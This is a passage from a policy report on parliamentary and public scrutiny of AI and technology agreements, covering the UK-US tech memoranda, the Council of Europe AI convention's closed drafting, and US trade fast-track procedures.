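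The trade talks gave Parliament some warning that more agreements with Washington were coming. But as with the 2024 memorandum, there is no sign that either government published a draft or consulted the public on the terms. Companies were more closely involved. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

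Three months later the United States suspended the deal. Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax had frustrated American officials, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away the tax or digital regulation.

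Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. His condition closely matched the one in the memorandum. The 180-day notice period therefore gave little protection, because the United States could stop cooperating whenever it judged the trade talks too slow.

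Work tentatively restarted in February 2026 on civil nuclear technology and a summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti, summarising the same Financial Times report, added that the AI and quantum parts were stalled. Kirkwood found that the revival was still partial by late October. The disputes over the tax and online safety remained unresolved, and companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges. If the AI part ever took effect, it lasted about three months before the suspension.

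### What the 2010 Act covers

Parliament would have had a formal role if either agreement had been a treaty that required ratification. Under section 20 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must lay such a treaty before Parliament and publish it. The government can then ratify it if 21 sitting days pass without either House resolving against ratification.

The two Houses have different powers to object. If the House of Lords votes against ratification, ministers can still go ahead after explaining why. If the House of Commons does so, the ministers' explanation starts another period of 21 sitting days in which it can object again, and in theory it could repeat this indefinitely. The Commons has never used the power, and the Lords has voted against a treaty only once, over the Rwanda asylum agreement in January 2024, according to *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith,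 2025). Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general, was then chair of the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties for Parliament.

The Commons rarely gets the chance to object because the Act guarantees neither a debate nor a vote, and the government can refuse to provide time for one. It did so in 2025 when the opposition requested a debate on the treaty transferring sovereignty over the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records Lord Callanan, a Conservative, telling the Lords that this broke a promise dating from 1924. That year the minister Arthur Ponsonby began the practice of laying treaties before Parliament for 21 days and promised time for a debate if the opposition formally requested one. Without a debate, the 21 days can run out and the government can ratify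 even if many MPs object.

The time limit also makes it hard to study a treaty properly. Goldsmith's committee had just over three weeks to report on the Chagos treaty, and on another occasion it had to report without taking any evidence. It usually gets three to four months for a free trade agreement, because the government shares the text before the 21 days begin. The government does not do this for smaller deals on technology or digital trade, so a binding version of the Technology Prosperity Deal might have received only the 21 days.

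### Parliament's complaints about memoranda

Parliamentary committees have complained for years that the Act leaves out important political agreements. In 2019 the House of Lords European Union Committee's *Scrutiny of international agreements* warned of a "scrutiny gap". The International Agreements Committee later asked the government to deposit significant memoranda with Parliament. According to Irish Legal News, it argued that scrutiny would become optional without predictable criteria for depositing them.

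The government replied in May 2022 that it had never accepted a convention of routinely publishing non-binding arrangements or submitting them to Parliament, according to Hansard (2022). Lord Kerr, a former ambassador, thought the word "routinely" missed the point. He said in Hansard's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022) that embassies and ministries exchange many memoranda on matters such as visiting troops and diplomatic premises, and that the committee had only ever wanted to see the important ones.

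The committee's strongest example was the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which the government first arranged by memorandum in April 2022. In *Significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement expressed by Lords committee* (2022), the committee objected that nobody could legally enforce the safeguards for the people sent there. The Lords could not vote on ratification until the government later made a treaty with Rwanda. They then voted against it, though ministers could override that vote.

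The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee wanted MPs to vote on every treaty and have a say in negotiating mandates. It also called for a public repository of non-binding instruments. According to Wired-Gov, the government rejected the repository as impractical in April 2024. Donelan signed the institutes' memorandum the same month.

In June 2025, the Foreign Office minister Catherine West gave evidence to the Lords committee for its *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025). Lord Hannay, a committee member, said that dividing a trade deal with the United States into agreements on separate sectors looked like "a carefully constructed loophole". West answered that full free trade agreements were more complex and deserved their own procedure. She said ministers should draw Parliament's attention to memoranda that raised questions of public importance.

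As further proof that scrutiny worked, West cited a briefing the committee had received from the chief trade negotiator. Goldsmith welcomed the briefing but pointed out that it was off the record, so the committee could not use it as evidence in its reports. It may have helped a few peers ask better questions, but it did not inform anyone else.

On 11 September 2025 the committee published *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*. It recommended a central registry of significant non-binding instruments, with the texts sent to Parliament, and in the longer term a law requiring Parliament's consent to significant treaties. The British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal a week later.

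The government formally replied in December. Lord German, another member of the committee, told the Lords in March 2026 that ministers had promised "appropriate and timely information" about significant instruments. He objected that ministers themselves would decide which instruments were significant, and that receiving information was not the same as scrutinising a decision.

Baroness Chapman, the minister who answered him, said that non-binding instruments were useful, generally uncontentious and "not about new policy". Her examples included statements of shared values and promises to help protect the rainforest. Asked how many the government had made, she said she did not even know how many she had signed in almost two years at the Foreign Office. It is hard to see how ministers can be confident that few of these instruments matter without a count. Chapman did accept that some contain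 important policy, and was open to a committee to sort through them if Parliament wanted one.

In a follow-up letter, Chapman (2026) promised that the government would give reasons whenever it refused extra time to examine a treaty. The letter did not mention memoranda.

### Does technical cooperation need a vote?

There is a good case for letting testing bodies cooperate without a vote. Scientists who compare ways of evaluating a model impose no duties on the public, and they need to revise their methods as models change. Twenty-one sitting days usually take more than a month, and by then a developer may have released the model the scientists wanted to test. Kerr's point about embassy paperwork also applies to routine exchanges of staff or software.

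Most of the 2024 memorandum fits this description. The clause on sharing information is more sensitive, because the institutes may hold companies' trade secrets or details of dangerous weaknesses in their models. Legislators could reasonably ask who will see that material and how both sides will protect it, and they could probably find out from a published text and a committee hearing. Testing standards could also become a political matter if a government later required companies to meet them, but Parliament could vote on the law that imposed the requirement.

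The Technology Prosperity Deal is much harder to describe as technical cooperation. Only one of its eight items on AI concerns the testing institutes, while the item on policy frameworks relates to how strictly Britain should regulate AI. In the nuclear section, the governments set targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites. These choices about economic policy and regulation do not resemble Chapman's examples.

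The link to trade makes the limits on scrutiny matter more. The United States withheld the memorandum's benefits while pressing Britain on online safety and the digital services tax, neither of which the memorandum mentions. As defenders of the present system can point out, Parliament would still have the final say, an important protection, because ministers cannot abolish a tax or rewrite the Online Safety Act by memorandum. But Goldsmith's committee argues that ministers have usually settled the policy by the time Parliament sees the legislation to carry it out. MPs would then have to choose between accepting the concession and breaking a promise to an ally. Such a concession is possible on the tax, which Andy Burnham's government said in August 2026 it was willing to discuss with Washington.

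Earlier scrutiny might have drawn attention to the condition that made the suspension so easy, though a vote at Westminster would probably not have prevented it, because the decision was American. Goldsmith also reported several peers' argument that British negotiators gain from being able to say, "That will not wash in Westminster". The argument seems most plausible when the other government wants changes to British law, as the United States did here, but it is not evidence that a vote would have won Britain better terms.

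Hannay more modestly proposed that the government publish the criteria it uses to decide whether an agreement should go through the 2010 Act. Criteria based on an agreement's subject and likely effects would be more useful than the present test of legal form, because cooperation between technical bodies can involve very different risks. In September 2026, for example, Burnham announced a partnership between a British defence AI taskforce and the US Department of War's AI office to speed up delivery of military systems that work together. If the two governments made that arrangement by memorandum, it falls outside the Act, just as a joint test of a public chatbot does.

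## The Council of Europe's AI convention

Britain and the United States have also signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which will bind them if they ratify it. The convention deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, although it is not yet in force. It was drawn up at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and opens many of its treaties to countries outside Europe. Council officials consulted the public before negotiations began, but governments later wrote the text in a group that excluded everyone else.

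### From consultation to negotiation

The Council of Europe set up a preparatory committee in September 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that member states made the formal decisions, while companies, academics and civil society groups could speak, submit papers and join working groups. Hoxtell's study draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks. In December 2020 the committee recommended a binding treaty.

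A public consultation between March and May 2021 drew 260 responses. Most respondents supported a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. Some companies and technical experts feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation. The early timing helped because no government yet had a draft to defend, but it also meant that respondents could not comment on the compromises governments reached two or three years later.

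In its last report, in December 2021, the committee recommended that the treaty cover AI activities by both public and private bodies, according to De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI*. De Capitani is a trustee of the European arm of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the process.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. It admitted outside groups as observers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement* (2022), which five of those groups signed, observers at first had the same right to speak as anyone else.

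When the committee first read a text, the "zero draft", in September 2022, the European Commission and EU member states could only ask questions about it. They could not take an official position because the EU had not yet agreed a negotiating mandate. Hoxtell found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received a mandate that November. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, and the committee finished in March 2024, four months after its original deadline. The best-documented delay therefore came from the EU's own preparations, including its work on the AI Act, and had little to do with consulting outsiders.

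### Who could join the drafting

At the same September meeting, the committee created a drafting group made up only of "potential Parties", meaning the EU and governments that might join the treaty. The International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States proposed the group and that Canada and Britain spoke in support.

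The ICC also wrote that the committee never formally approved the proposal and that the minutes wrongly presented it as agreed. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the news outlet Euractiv reported the same in January 2023 and added that the United States had put pressure on the Council's secretariat. But the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated the last day of the meeting, already includes the drafting group and records that the committee adopted the list. This makes it less likely that the secretariat added the decision afterwards. Delegates may still have approved the list without noticing the decision, or without wanting to reopen the point.

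Euractiv reported that the United States' motive was to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that governments would speak more candidly, since earlier positions had leaked. The two accounts are compatible, because a government that fears leaks also wants to keep its position private.

Other governments besides the United States also wanted more privacy. CAIDP had already objected to an EU suggestion to substantially revise the consultation process, in its *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Treaty on AI* (2022). Hoxtell reports that the Commission first favoured including civil society in the drafting but gave way after some EU member states sided with Britain and the United States.

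Observers tried to reverse the decision in January 2023. AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and others asked to join the drafting group, or at least to watch it without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session. Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the decision, the ICC reported, and the other delegations agreed.

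The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered observers a different way to take part. They could attend a plenary session before and after each drafting session. They could also propose wording before the drafters met, receive the new text and the reasons for it a few days later, and comment again in writing and at the next plenary.

Schneider's procedure gave observers real access, but they had trouble using it. Hoxtell found that they had little time to study drafts and often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments noticed them. De Capitani expected observers to have less than 24 hours with the revised text for the last session, in March 2024. The drafting group's documents were also classified, so observers could not freely ask their members for advice. The ICC, for instance, had planned to share drafts with its member companies.

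The wider public saw several drafts. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published the zero draft and comments on it in January 2023. The committee released a revised version the next month, a working draft in July and another draft in December. This was far more than the public saw of the British–American memoranda or the Shenzhen understanding. People could see how the text changed, but not which government had asked for each change.

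In a July 2023 statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, civil society groups said they deeply regretted being excluded from both formal and informal drafting meetings. They argued that the exclusion broke with the Council's usual practice and with the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. Schneider had said in January that involving outside groups did not mean opening every discussion to them, and that the preparatory committee had already heard from them at length.

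Schneider was right that the groups had influenced the early work, but the hardest compromises came later. Letting observers watch in silence would have taken up no speaking time, though it would not have addressed the worry about leaks. Nobody seems to have proposed a middle course, such as admitting a few observers bound to confidentiality.

Seven members of the House of Representatives also objected, in an October 2023 letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023). They cited press reports that the American delegation had sought to remove civil society from the drafting, and urged the delegation to support full participation and a treaty that covered companies. Like the senators who wrote to Trump before the Washington summit, they had learned of their government's position from the press and did not get what they asked for.

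### Companies and national security

The zero draft's treatment of private companies is unclear. Statewatch read the draft as applying only to AI systems run by the public sector. But the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September 2022 session describes the draft's public-sector rules as "additional requirements", and notes that some delegations wanted the treaty to focus mainly on public authorities. They would have had little reason to ask for that focus if the draft already had it.

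By June 2023 the United States had proposed that the treaty cover AI systems that governments used or that others ran for them, and that each country could choose to extend it to other companies. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that Britain, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies. The EU wanted to cover companies by default and let countries opt out. Both versions would have let the United States exempt its companies, but the EU's would have required it to declare the exemption openly in a human rights treaty.

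American negotiators also had a legal reason for their position. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and the Biden administration could direct federal agencies and their contractors but had little power over other companies. Hoxtell's interviewees said the negotiators did not want to get ahead of domestic policymaking. The negotiators avoided promises that only Congress could keep, so Congress affected the text without holding a vote.

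The talks reached deadlock in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only Britain belonged to the Council and had a vote. The other four had leverage because the Council wanted them to sign.

Both sides also lobbied in public. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter Council of Europe AI Convention* (2024) called on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. On 24 January, SIIA (2024), an American software trade association, published a letter urging Blinken to oppose binding standards for private industry, arguing that such standards would surrender American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body".

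The final text is a compromise. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI activities, but it can choose how and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The compromise falls well short of covering companies and public authorities equally, but it is stronger than the American proposal of 2023, under which a country that made no declaration would have had no duties concerning private companies.

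The zero draft excluded national defence because the Council's founding statute puts defence outside its work. De Capitani found that governments were discussing a broader exemption for national security by mid-2023, and that the December draft contained several possible wordings of it.

On national security, the EU wanted the narrower treaty. Its member states had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the convention. According to Hoxtell's interviewees, American officials argued for including it, partly because governments that abused human rights would then find it harder to join. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributed the exemption to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act.

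The United States eventually gave way. Article 3 exempts national security activities on the understanding that governments conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law. Hoxtell credits civil society with winning this qualification.

### What closed drafting changed

Euractiv reported that governments wanted secrecy especially because Washington had been trying to narrow the treaty from the start. The United States may well have closed the drafting in order to exempt its companies, but that motive would not show that secrecy produced the result.

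Some delegations had already asked for a focus on the public sector in September 2022, with observers present, and the United States presented its opt-in proposal in a plenary session. By January 2024 journalists, campaigners and trade associations knew the main positions, and the publicity did not change them much. The American position also reflected the lack of a federal AI law, while the EU's position on national security reflected its mandate. Open drafting would have removed neither constraint. The use of a closed drafting group therefore probably did not determine who and what the treaty covered.

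Closed drafting may have mattered more for provisions that attracted less attention. The zero draft named certain AI practices that governments might have to prohibit, and it set different rules for significant and unacceptable risks. De Capitani found that both were gone by December 2023. The final treaty instead leaves bans and moratoria to national authorities. Some duties in the December draft would have required states only to "seek to ensure" a result. Digital Watch reported that negotiators later cut provisions on health, the environment and human oversight.

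An informed observer might have changed a negotiator's mind on these points, since no government had threatened to leave the talks over them. But the published drafts do not show who proposed the cuts or what arguments the drafters heard. Some governments wanted a less detailed treaty anyway, so negotiators might have cut the same provisions even in an open meeting.

Observers did have some influence from outside the drafting group. Officials told Hoxtell that civil society groups' arguments affected their positions and the wording of the text, particularly in the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty. Hoxtell also credits these groups with Article 16, which requires governments to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That is less certain, because the zero draft already had a chapter on assessing risks and impacts, and the groups may only have helped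 to keep the requirement in the text.

Companies also lost access to the drafting, but they had less reason to object. They realised early on that the treaty would place few new burdens on them, and their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the committee released its July 2023 draft.

### Signatures and approval at home

In March 2024, the committee announced that it had finished the text, which the public could not yet read (Lamont 2024, *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*). The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 17 May. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including Britain, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026.

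Of the convention's signatories, only the EU had ratified it as of 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Four more parties must therefore ratify, including at least three Council members. If the last of them ratified in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

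None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, because the EU signed on their behalf. Unless that changes, the three ratifications must come from Council members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino, so a few small states could bring the treaty into force without any leading AI power except the EU.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, almost exactly two years after its adoption. The Commission had sent its proposal to EU ministers in June 2025. In early 2026 the European Parliament gave the consent that EU law required, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article's title refers to signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024, and the vote cleared the way for ratification.

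Members of the European Parliament had little reason to reject the convention, because the AI Act already met the EU's obligations under it. The large majority is therefore weak evidence that Parliament would accept a treaty requiring major new laws. The vote does show that a legislature can approve an AI treaty within a year of receiving a formal proposal.

No national government had completed ratification by October 2026. Some governments may not have asked their parliaments for approval yet, so the delay does not show that parliaments are blocking the treaty. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and planned to review its laws with experts and civil society before ratifying, the news site Meta.mk reported. In Britain, the 2010 Act requires the government to lay the convention before Parliament, which would give MPs a chance to object. They had no such chance with the technology memoranda.

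The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Biden's negotiators had kept the treaty close to what the executive branch could already do, including under his order on federal agencies' use of AI. That made it easier to sign without new legislation, but it left the convention with little support at home once Trump rescinded the order. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo, though waiting for one might have kept the United States out of the talks.

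### Did secrecy win more signatories?

Defenders of closed drafting can argue that all five governments that threatened in January 2024 to stay out later signed, and that private talks may have helped them reach a compromise. Many European governments also thought wide participation was worth a less ambitious text. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* names Germany, France and Spain among them.

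The flexible wording explains those five signatures better than the private talks do, because the governments had threatened to leave over the treaty's possible coverage of companies, not over campaigners observing the drafting. None of the five has ratified the treaty, so it does not yet bind any of them.

Critics argue that the Council weakened the treaty for every country to satisfy a few. *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Hickok and Shattuck, 2024) proposed keeping a broad treaty and letting reluctant governments take specific exceptions when they ratified. Other countries would then have accepted a higher standard. But De Capitani, another critic, doubted that the United States or Canada would sign a treaty covering companies even if it let them opt out. A stronger text would probably have had fewer signatories, at least at first.

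The weaker text also matters more in countries without a law like the EU's AI Act, where a firm treaty obligation might have led the government to regulate companies. In the EU, the AI Act applies whatever the convention requires.

Even if governments needed to negotiate in private, they did not need every restriction they imposed. The committee published successive drafts anyway, so it could have let observers discuss new versions with their members without much harm to the negotiations. It could also have given observers a week with the last revision instead of less than a day. More than two years after the treaty opened for signature, it is hard to argue that a week's delay would have mattered.

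## American trade agreements: advance notice, consultation and a guaranteed vote

The American officials who negotiated the Council of Europe's convention avoided promises that only Congress could keep. Trade negotiators have often been able to make such promises because Congress had agreed in advance to vote on any agreement they reached. Under this arrangement, called trade promotion authority or fast track, Congress sets objectives for the talks and receives notice of the negotiations. In return, the president is guaranteed that each house will vote on the agreement within a set time, by simple majority and without amendments. The latest version, passed in 2015, lapsed in July 2021.

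### How the bargain arose

The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce, but the president negotiates with foreign governments. Congress set tariff rates itself for about 150 years. In 1934 it began letting presidents agree to tariff cuts and put them into effect without another vote, as long as the cuts stayed within limits Congress had already approved.

That method stopped working in the 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019), because negotiators had turned to other obstacles to trade, such as safety certification and rules on government purchasing. Removing them could require changes to American law that Congress could not approve before it knew what they were. Each agreement therefore needed its own bill, and a single amendment could undo a compromise that had taken years to reach.

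Congress created fast track in the Trade Act of 1974 to solve this problem, and renewed it in 1979, 1988, 2002 and 2015. Supporters say foreign governments will hold back their most sensitive concessions if they expect Congress to rewrite the deal. Opponents reply that trade agreements now affect so much domestic policy that legislators should be able to amend the bills that implement them, as they can other bills.

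The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) reports that Congress has approved every agreement that presidents submitted under fast track. This record makes the procedure look more effective than it is, since presidents can hold back an agreement they expect Congress to reject. Fast track is also not always necessary. Congress approved a free trade agreement with Jordan under its ordinary rules, because the agreement covered little trade and few people objected to it.

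### The clock in the 2015 Act

The Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act, which the U.S. Congress published as *114th Congress Public Law 26*, set the following timetable:

1. At least 90 days before talks begin, the president notifies Congress in writing of the starting date and the specific American objectives.
2. At least 30 days before talks begin, the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, publishes a detailed summary of those objectives. The office must keep it up to date.
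3. At least 90 days before signature, the president tells Congress that he intends to sign. By then he must also have given the details to the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency.
4. At least 60 days before signature, the Trade Representative publishes the text online.
5. Within 60 days after signature, the president sends Congress a list of the changes to American law that the agreement requires. The commission has 105 days after signature to report on the agreement's likely effects on jobs, consumers and particular industries.
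6. At least 30 days before submitting a bill to carry out the agreement, the president sends Congress the final text and a draft account of what federal agencies will do.
7. Once the bill arrives, committees in each house have 45 session days to consider it. If they do nothing, it goes to the floor anyway.

A floor vote must follow within 15 days of the committee stage, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 1356* (2008), a record of congressional votes. Debate in each house is limited to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster the bill. A bill that changes tariffs must start in the House, which has up to 60 session days to act, and the Senate then has up to 30 more (The Washington Times, 2008). Only days when the chamber meets count, so the 90 days can stretch over many months.

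These deadlines address the main weakness of the Article II route, where a treaty can sit in a Senate committee for decades. But they begin only when the president submits a bill, and the Act sets no deadline for that.

The public sees the objectives before talks begin and the text before signature, while the partners can still change it without a formal amendment. In between, the Trade Representative's guidelines did not provide for publishing negotiating positions or drafts. Members of Congress had much better access, because the Act entitled any of them to see the relevant documents, including classified ones.

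The Act also discouraged secret side deals. If the president did not disclose a related understanding with a foreign government, oral or written, to Congress before the bill was introduced, it had no force in American law. The Case-Zablocki Act has no comparable penalty.

### How Congress can withdraw the promise

The 2015 Act gave Congress several ways to cancel the fast vote. Either house could have refused to extend the authority beyond July 2018. The two houses could also cancel the fast vote on a particular agreement by passing separate resolutions within 60 days of each other, on the grounds that the president had failed to consult or that the agreement made no progress towards the objectives. A new procedure allowed one house to act alone, though the Senate would normally need 60 votes to get past a filibuster.

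Ordinary members had limited control over these procedures. The two-house resolution could reach the floor only if the committees that handle trade (Ways and Means in the House and Finance in the Senate) approved it. A president who kept those committees satisfied was therefore fairly safe from the resolution, even if other legislators felt ignored.

Each house can also change its own rules, as the House did in April 2008. President George W. Bush had sent it a trade agreement with Colombia over the objections of House leaders. Fast track had expired the previous year but still covered the agreement because negotiators had completed it in November 2006, according to *H.Res. 1092* (2008), a briefing for legislators. Two days after Bush submitted the agreement, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline for voting on it.

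The U.S. House of Representatives' one-sentence resolution, *H. Res. 1092* (2008), exempted the Colombia bill from two subsections of the 1974 Act. Kane (2008), in *House Delays Deliberation of Colombia Pact*, reported that this gave Speaker Nancy Pelosi as much time as she wanted. Republicans accused Democrats of subverting long-standing law. A supporter of the resolution answered in the Congressional Record (2008) that the 1974 Act itself allowed the House to suspend the procedure. The supporter was right about the law, because fast track is a rule of each house and the Constitution lets each house set its own rules.

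Pelosi said Congress should do more for the American economy first and wanted to work with Bush on a second stimulus package, the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia trade pact on hold* reported. Her public reasons had little to do with Colombia. Bush called the vote "unprecedented and unfortunate". The vote delayed the agreement for more than three years, until Congress approved it in 2011. The episode shows foreign governments that fast track is a promise about procedure that a simple majority of one house can break for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

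House leaders tried something similar in February 2026, this time to protect the president. An emergency-powers law guaranteed members a vote on ending President Trump's tariffs, and the leaders proposed a rule to block such votes until 31 July. The House rejected the rule by 217 votes to 214, with three Republicans joining all the Democrats, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). One of the three, Thomas Massie, complained that the rule "literally says a day is not a day". Either house could use a similar rule to block a guaranteed vote on an AI agreement, so the guarantee would last only as long as a majority in each house wanted to keep it.

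### Who advises the negotiators

The Trade Representative asks the public for comments through notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and holds hearings. For example, officials took written comments and held hearings in June 2017, two months before talks to replace the North American Free Trade Agreement began. The 2015 Act also created a Chief Transparency Officer to help the public follow trade talks.

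In 1974 Congress set up a more privileged channel, a three-tier system of advisory committees. The top tier is a 30-member committee that the president appoints from business, labour, and state and local government. The second tier consists of policy committees on labour, the environment, agriculture, Africa, and relations with state and local governments. The third consists of 17 technical committees, 16 for industrial sectors and one for agriculture.

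Committee members with security clearances can see negotiating documents that concern their sector, including classified ones. The committees must report on an agreement within 30 days of the president's notice that he will sign it, so their reports are due at least 60 days before signature. The labour committee can therefore tell Congress that an agreement is bad for workers before the United States commits itself.

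Critics say this system lets industry write trade policy. The committee structure gives them some support, because business sectors have 16 technical committees while unions and environmental groups have one policy committee each. Companies can also comment on specific wording in drafts that most of the public cannot read. But the number of committees does not show how many members each has or whose advice negotiators follow.

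Defenders can reply that a manufacturer often knows better than an official which foreign regulation keeps its products out. *Trade and the Separation of Powers*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that legislators' local interests, too, do trade policy more good than people usually suppose. These are good reasons to ask companies for information, but they do not justify giving companies so many more of the places that give access to drafts.

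Abolishing the committees would not necessarily reduce corporate influence either. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, makes the same complaint about the Trump administration's recent trade deals, which it says officials negotiated in complete secrecy and without public participation. If it is right, companies can do well without a formal consultation system because they have other ways to reach officials. Unions and environmental groups may depend more on such a system.

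Confidential advisers like these might also have suited the Council of Europe's talks. But an adviser who cannot show a draft to colleagues has to judge it largely alone, so the choice of advisers matters almost as much as the decision to consult.

### Two agreements under fast track

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement followed the 2015 timetable closely until signature. The first Trump administration notified Congress on 18 May 2017 that it intended to negotiate, published its objectives on 17 July and opened talks on 16 August, exactly 90 days after the notice. It announced a preliminary deal with Mexico on 27 August 2018 and four days later gave notice that it would sign. Canada joined on 30 September, and the three countries signed on 30 November.

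The process took 561 days from first notice to signature, including 410 days of talks. The notice rules added at most 151 days, about a quarter of the total. The actual delay was probably shorter, because negotiators needed some of that time to prepare and lawyers needed some of it to check the text.

Approval was slower because Democrats, who had won the House in November 2018, refused to pass the agreement as signed. In December 2019 the three governments agreed on changes that strengthened enforcement of labour rights and removed a guarantee of long market exclusivity for some drugs. Congress then passed the bill with large majorities from both parties, and the agreement entered into force in July 2020.

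Legislators thus got parts of a signed agreement rewritten, which they can seldom do. They succeeded partly because only two other governments had to consent, and both badly wanted to keep their access to the American market. House leaders could also wait, because the administration had little to gain from submitting a bill that would fail. The ban on amendments still allowed these changes, but they had to be negotiated with Mexico and Canada before the bill was submitted.

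The rest of Congress and the public saw less of this second round. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced. Its committees also skipped the "mock markup", an informal session in which they normally suggest changes to a draft bill. The 2015 Act had given everyone 60 days to read the first text but did not make clear what should happen if governments revised it. An AI agreement would need a rule for this, because last-minute changes often win the deciding votes.

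The United States and eleven other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016, when fast track was available. President Barack Obama never submitted a bill because he lacked the votes, and both main candidates to succeed him opposed the agreement. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, days after taking office. The other eleven countries went ahead with a revised version.

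People who think legislatures obstruct useful agreements can fairly cite this case, since the need for approval kept the United States out of a pact that its partners still wanted. Opponents of the agreement would say that the system protected the country from a bad deal. Either way, the notice periods did little harm. The agreement failed because it had too little political support. Fast track requires Congress to vote on an agreement only after the president submits it, and the president was afraid to submit this one.

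### Deals without a vote since 2021

President Biden did not ask Congress to renew fast track when it expired. His administration made narrower agreements without advance approval, including one with Japan on critical minerals in March 2023 and one with Taiwan that June. The second Trump administration went much further, making tariff deals with the European Union and Britain in 2025, including the outline trade agreement on which the Technology Prosperity Deal depended. According to Public Citizen, the administration had concluded nine "agreements on reciprocal trade" and nine framework deals by the time the Trade Representative testified to Congress in 2026.

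The legal basis of these trade agreements is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) calls them "hybrid" because it is unclear how far they rest on the president's own powers or on powers delegated by Congress. It casts doubt on whether a president can make a binding trade agreement alone. In 1953 an appeals court struck down an executive agreement that kept out foreign potatoes, reasoning that only Congress could regulate foreign commerce. In 1974 another court upheld foreign steelmakers' promises to limit their exports, but on the ground that nobody could enforce them.

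A president's legal authority to make an agreement alone is therefore clearer when the other side's commitments are weaker. Public Citizen argues that the reciprocal trade agreements are comprehensive and binding. If so, the president's authority to make them alone is more doubtful.

In *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, LeClercq (2026) argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade talks by letting the authority lapse, and that rushed deals with unrealistic commitments followed. Her example is an agreement with Cambodia that the Trump administration negotiated in a few months in 2025. LeClercq was a labour official at the Trade Representative's office during Trump's first term, and she criticises both Trump's and Biden's trade policies.

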